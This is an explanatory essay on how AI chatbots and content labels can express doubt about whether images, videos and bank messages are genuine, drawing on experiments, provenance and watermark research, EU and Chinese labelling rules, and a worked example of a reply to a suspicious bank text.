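A system can most easily express doubt by attaching the same sentence to every answer, such as a reminder that images may be AI-generated. Experiments on general warnings like this give little reason to use them. A notice that deepfakes exist made American voters more suspicious of real footage without helping them spot fakes. No experiment seems to have tested the reminders that chatbots use. These may do less harm than a warning above a video, because people stop reading a sentence they see every day.

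Saying "I cannot verify this" is more honest than giving a wrong verdict, but the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues is nearly the only evidence on how people respond to it. In that experiment, unsure answers from ChatGPT raised belief in false headlines and did not significantly change belief in true ones. The wording could be one reason, because these answers often began with "It is possible that". Participants may also have noticed that most headlines with an unsure verdict were true. Thirteen of the 15 were, so in this experiment it was sensible to believe such a headline a little more. Because only two were false, the result could also depend on those two headlines.

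Either way, the phrase leaves readers to guess why the system could not verify the item. The system may not have searched, may have searched and found nothing, or may have found conflicting reports, and it should say which. If a thorough search finds no record of a presidential announcement, that is good evidence against it, but failing to find a neighbour's holiday photograph is no evidence that it is fake. ChatGPT would have done far less harm if, instead of denying Maduro's capture, it had said "I haven't searched the news for this, and my information may be out of date".

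### Probabilities

Expressing doubt as a precise probability can mislead people. During the war, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours that he had been killed. People who wanted to believe the rumours ran the video through Hive, an AI detector, and shared the result, a 96.9% probability that AI had made it. Comparison with other pictures of the same café confirmed that the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues think the detector erred because a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background.

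Even a well-made score has to be adjusted for how common fakes are among the videos that people actually check. Suppose that 96.9% was the correct probability in a test where half the items were fake. The evidence would then favour "fake" by 31 to 1. If only 2% of the videos that people check are fake, the same evidence gives a probability of only 39%.

The confidence that language models state is often a poor guide to whether they are right. In the portrait test, it was largely uninformative for models released by June 2026, but more informative for the leading models released in July. People's confidence in their own ability correlated with their accuracy at 0.38.

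There seem to be no experiments that give some people a probability and others a plain verdict, then count how many genuine and fake items each group accepts. Until someone runs one, rough wording that matches a tested error rate ("this tool is wrong about one real photograph in five") looks safer than a decimal probability.

### Reasons that a user can check

A reason specific to the item should help more, since anti-fraud training worked best when it pointed people to something definite. The human fact checks in the headline experiment included explanations, and they raised belief in true headlines. But they were also correct, unlike many of ChatGPT's, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of accuracy. In the workplace trial of email warnings, the version that listed reasons prevented slightly more clicks on fake emails than the short version,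 but nobody tested it on genuine email.

An AI model's explanation can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In the portrait study, each model gave a one-sentence reason for every verdict, 3,738 in all. The flaws and natural details the models mentioned matched their verdicts rather than the truth about the picture. A model that wrongly called a photograph AI-generated would still describe something suspicious in it. *Beyond Generation* includes a human audit of individual explanations, which found that Gemini 3 gave a correct and reasonable one in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 65%.

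An AI system should therefore give reasons for doubt that the user can confirm without trusting the system. "The skin looks too smooth" is a poor reason, because a worried user who looks for smooth skin will find it. A user can check a reason such as "Reuters published this photograph in May 2023." PolitiFact found this about a picture that people were sharing as a scene from the Iran war. The picture showed a Hezbollah military exercise. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, gave Factnameh's readers similar advice for questioning a chatbot. He suggested asking what is visible in a picture, what is too blurred to identify, and what someone would need to confirm elsewhere. Asking "Is this real?" pushes the model to guess beyond the image.

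### Provenance records and what their absence means

A provenance record gives evidence about a picture's authenticity that does not depend on how the picture looks. A camera or editing program attaches signed data about who made the file, when, and with what changes, and any later change that the record does not cover invalidates the signature. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) had 595 people in the United States and Britain rate pictures and videos in a mock Twitter feed, then rate them again with provenance records available.

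The records lowered trust in deceptive items, most of all in pictures composed from several sources, and participants judged the claims in those pictures more accurately. However, they judged some honest items less accurately. Records shown as incomplete or invalid lowered trust further and sometimes led people to disbelieve honest media. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. They also tested several icons and terms for the record and found no significant differences, so a better symbol is unlikely to prevent this confusion.

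An incomplete record usually has an ordinary explanation, such as a newspaper cropping the photograph with an older program. A missing record is usually even less suspicious. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 3% of genuine photographs carry a signed record, no fakes do, and 2% of all pictures are fake. A picture without a record then has a 2.06% chance of being fake, barely above the 2% base rate. A missing record is informative only when one was expected. If a news agency signed 99% of its photographs, an unsigned picture in its name would have a 67% chance of being fake at the same base rate.

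The reverse holds for AI watermarks, whose presence is strong evidence that an item is AI-generated and whose absence is weak evidence that it is real. In October 2026, Google opened a public website for checking SynthID marks. Novak (2026) notes in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the site recognises only pictures and videos from tools by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. If 60% of fakes came from those tools, finding no mark would lower the chance of a fake from 2% to 0.8%. That is useful, but the item could still be fake, and a forger can choose a tool that leaves no mark.

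A system that reports on either kind of record should therefore explain what the result can show. For example, it could say "This file has no provenance record, and most real photographs don't have one either." This is longer than a grey icon, but it would address the misunderstanding that Feng and colleagues found. Nobody appears to have tested whether such wording corrects it.

### Four words that people mix up

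| Word | What it claims | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-made | A program generated the item | Whether what it shows or states is true |
| Altered | Someone changed it after it was made | Whether the change affects its meaning |
| Unverified | The system has found no proof either way | Everything about the item itself |
| False | What the item states is untrue | How anyone made it |

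The mistakes described above show why a system needs all four. NewsGuard altered photographs by brightening them with AI. The photographs still showed what had happened, but three of the five detectors flagged most of them as AI-generated. Factnameh describes a video of an Israeli strike in Gaza that was neither AI-made nor altered, but that people passed off as an Iranian strike on Israel. Novak asked Gemini about a picture of President Trump and the politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini's answer was that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph, but AI had generated the whole picture.

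Without help, readers don't separate how an image was made from whether it is misleading. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, on misleading AI images, some labels described how the image was made, some warned that it could mislead, and some did both. On average, "generated using AI" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.18 standard deviations, "edited or digitally altered" by 0.12, and "could mislead people" by 0.14. So describing how an image was made reduced belief in the claim about as much as a direct warning did. Combining two cues did not multiply their effect.

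The inference happened to be right for those images because every claim was misleading. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises the worry that such labels also lower belief in accurate information illustrated with AI. This clearly happens with headlines. Altay and Gilardi found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even though they knew the label did not mean "false".

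A chatbot has an advantage over a label because it can say more. For example, it can say that AI probably made a picture of a flood, but that the flood did happen.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act deals with the first two words in the table. Under Article 50, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. Those who use AI to produce text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June, is voluntary.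 Its first section explains how providers can meet the marking duty.

Two details in the Act may limit general distrust. The marking duty leaves out AI tools that only assist with standard editing, which should spare some photographers the trouble they had with Meta's labels. The Act also makes an exception for reviewed text, so the articles that must carry a notice are mostly those without human oversight, which is what readers already assume "AI-generated" means. However, the Act defines a deepfake partly as content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", which combines authenticity and truthfulness when a label should separate them.

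China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, go further by requiring platforms to grade their certainty. If the file's metadata contains an AI mark, the platform must state that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must say that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected. These grades match the strength of the evidence well. It is not yet known whether readers treat "suspected" any differently from a flat statement, but Chinese platforms could find out from their own data.

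None of these rules covers a chatbot that answers a question about somebody else's picture, so developers have only their own general guidance on uncertainty for that case. The 2024 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) says they should be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than they have.

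Both principles would have prevented the flat denials about Venezuela. But the ranking doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, although calling a fraudulent message genuine may cost someone their savings, while calling a genuine message fraudulent may lead only to a phone call. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a model's 80% estimate that a message is fraudulent could be well calibrated without showing the user what to do about the message.

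### A reply about a bank message

Suppose a user pastes in a text message and asks whether it is real. The message is in the name of the user's bank and reports a blocked payment of £640. It asks the user to follow a link within 30 minutes if the payment was not theirs, and the link leads to an address that is not the bank's main one. A good reply might read:

> I can't tell from the text alone whether your bank sent this. Banks do send alerts about blocked payments, so it could be genuine. But the link doesn't go to your bank's own website, which is common in scams. It's safest not to use the link or any phone number in the message. You can check by opening your banking app, or ringing the number on the back of your card, and asking about the £640 payment. If the alert is real, the bank will be able to see it. If you have already entered your details, it's important to ring the bank now.

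Some invented figures show why the reply stops short of "this is a scam". If 30% of the bank messages people ask about are fraudulent, and an outside link appears in 95% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the genuine ones, a message with such a link has about an 80% chance of being fraudulent. A system that called every such message a scam would wrongly reject about one real alert for every four frauds it stopped, and some of those alerts would be about a theft in progress.

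Ringing the bank is the right advice at 20% as well as at 80%, because the call takes a few minutes and settles the question. The main reason to include a next step in the reply is that it makes the system useful even when its judgement is poor. It also protects genuine messages, which neither a verdict of "scam" nor a bare "I cannot verify this" would do.

The reply gives a reason that the user can confirm, and it describes the link without judging the whole message. It does not mention spelling or tone, because AI can now write a fraudulent text as well as a bank can. It also does not say that scams are everywhere, which is true but would only make the next real alert harder to believe.

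There is no direct evidence that a reply like this works better than a shorter one. Studies of email suggest that users may not check, since participants chose to look for more information about fewer than one phishing email in ten. Someone who has already asked a chatbot may be more willing to. Researchers could test the reply by giving people a mixture of real and fraudulent messages, mostly real, and randomly varying the response between a verdict, a bare "I cannot verify this" and the version above. They should measure what people believe, how many act on each kind of message and how many ring the bank.

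### The case for blunt warnings

A blunt warning is sometimes safer than a careful reply. If someone tells a chatbot that their bank's fraud team is on the line and wants them to move their savings to a "safe account" within the hour, the chatbot should open with "Stop. Don't send the money. Hang up."

The first argument for this is that a pause takes little time and a fraudulent transfer can lose a lot of money, so pausing is worthwhile even when fraud is unlikely, as with the pensioner who rings the bank back. A system can recommend a pause without being good at detecting fraud. The second argument is that someone who is frightened and under pressure from a persuasive stranger may take in only the first few words, and "it could be genuine" is what the stranger would want them to see. People were more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was unsure about them, which suggests that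 people can take a hedge as encouragement.

A blunt warning is also accurate here, and a balanced answer would understate the evidence. Banks do not ask customers to protect their savings by moving them to a new account, so the request itself is close to proof of fraud. The same is true of demands for payment in gift cards.

An AI system can be blunt about what to do without claiming to know who sent a message. The usual objection to blunt warnings is that they breed general distrust, and the trials of anti-fraud lessons do show some loss of interest in honest offers. But "Don't send money until you have rung your bank" is as firm as "this is a scam", and it is still correct if the message is genuine, in which case the call delays the bank by only ten minutes.

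Deciding who should get such warnings is harder. Age is an imperfect guide, because most older users who ask about a message are in no danger and many victims of fraud are young, even though accuracy in the portrait study fell from 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. The situation is a better guide than the person: a payment that can't be undone, a deadline, an instruction to keep it secret, or a caller who wants control of the user's computer. If blunt warnings appeared only in these situations, users would see them rarely enough to take them seriously. They would soon stop doing so if a chatbot used the same tone for every parcel notification.
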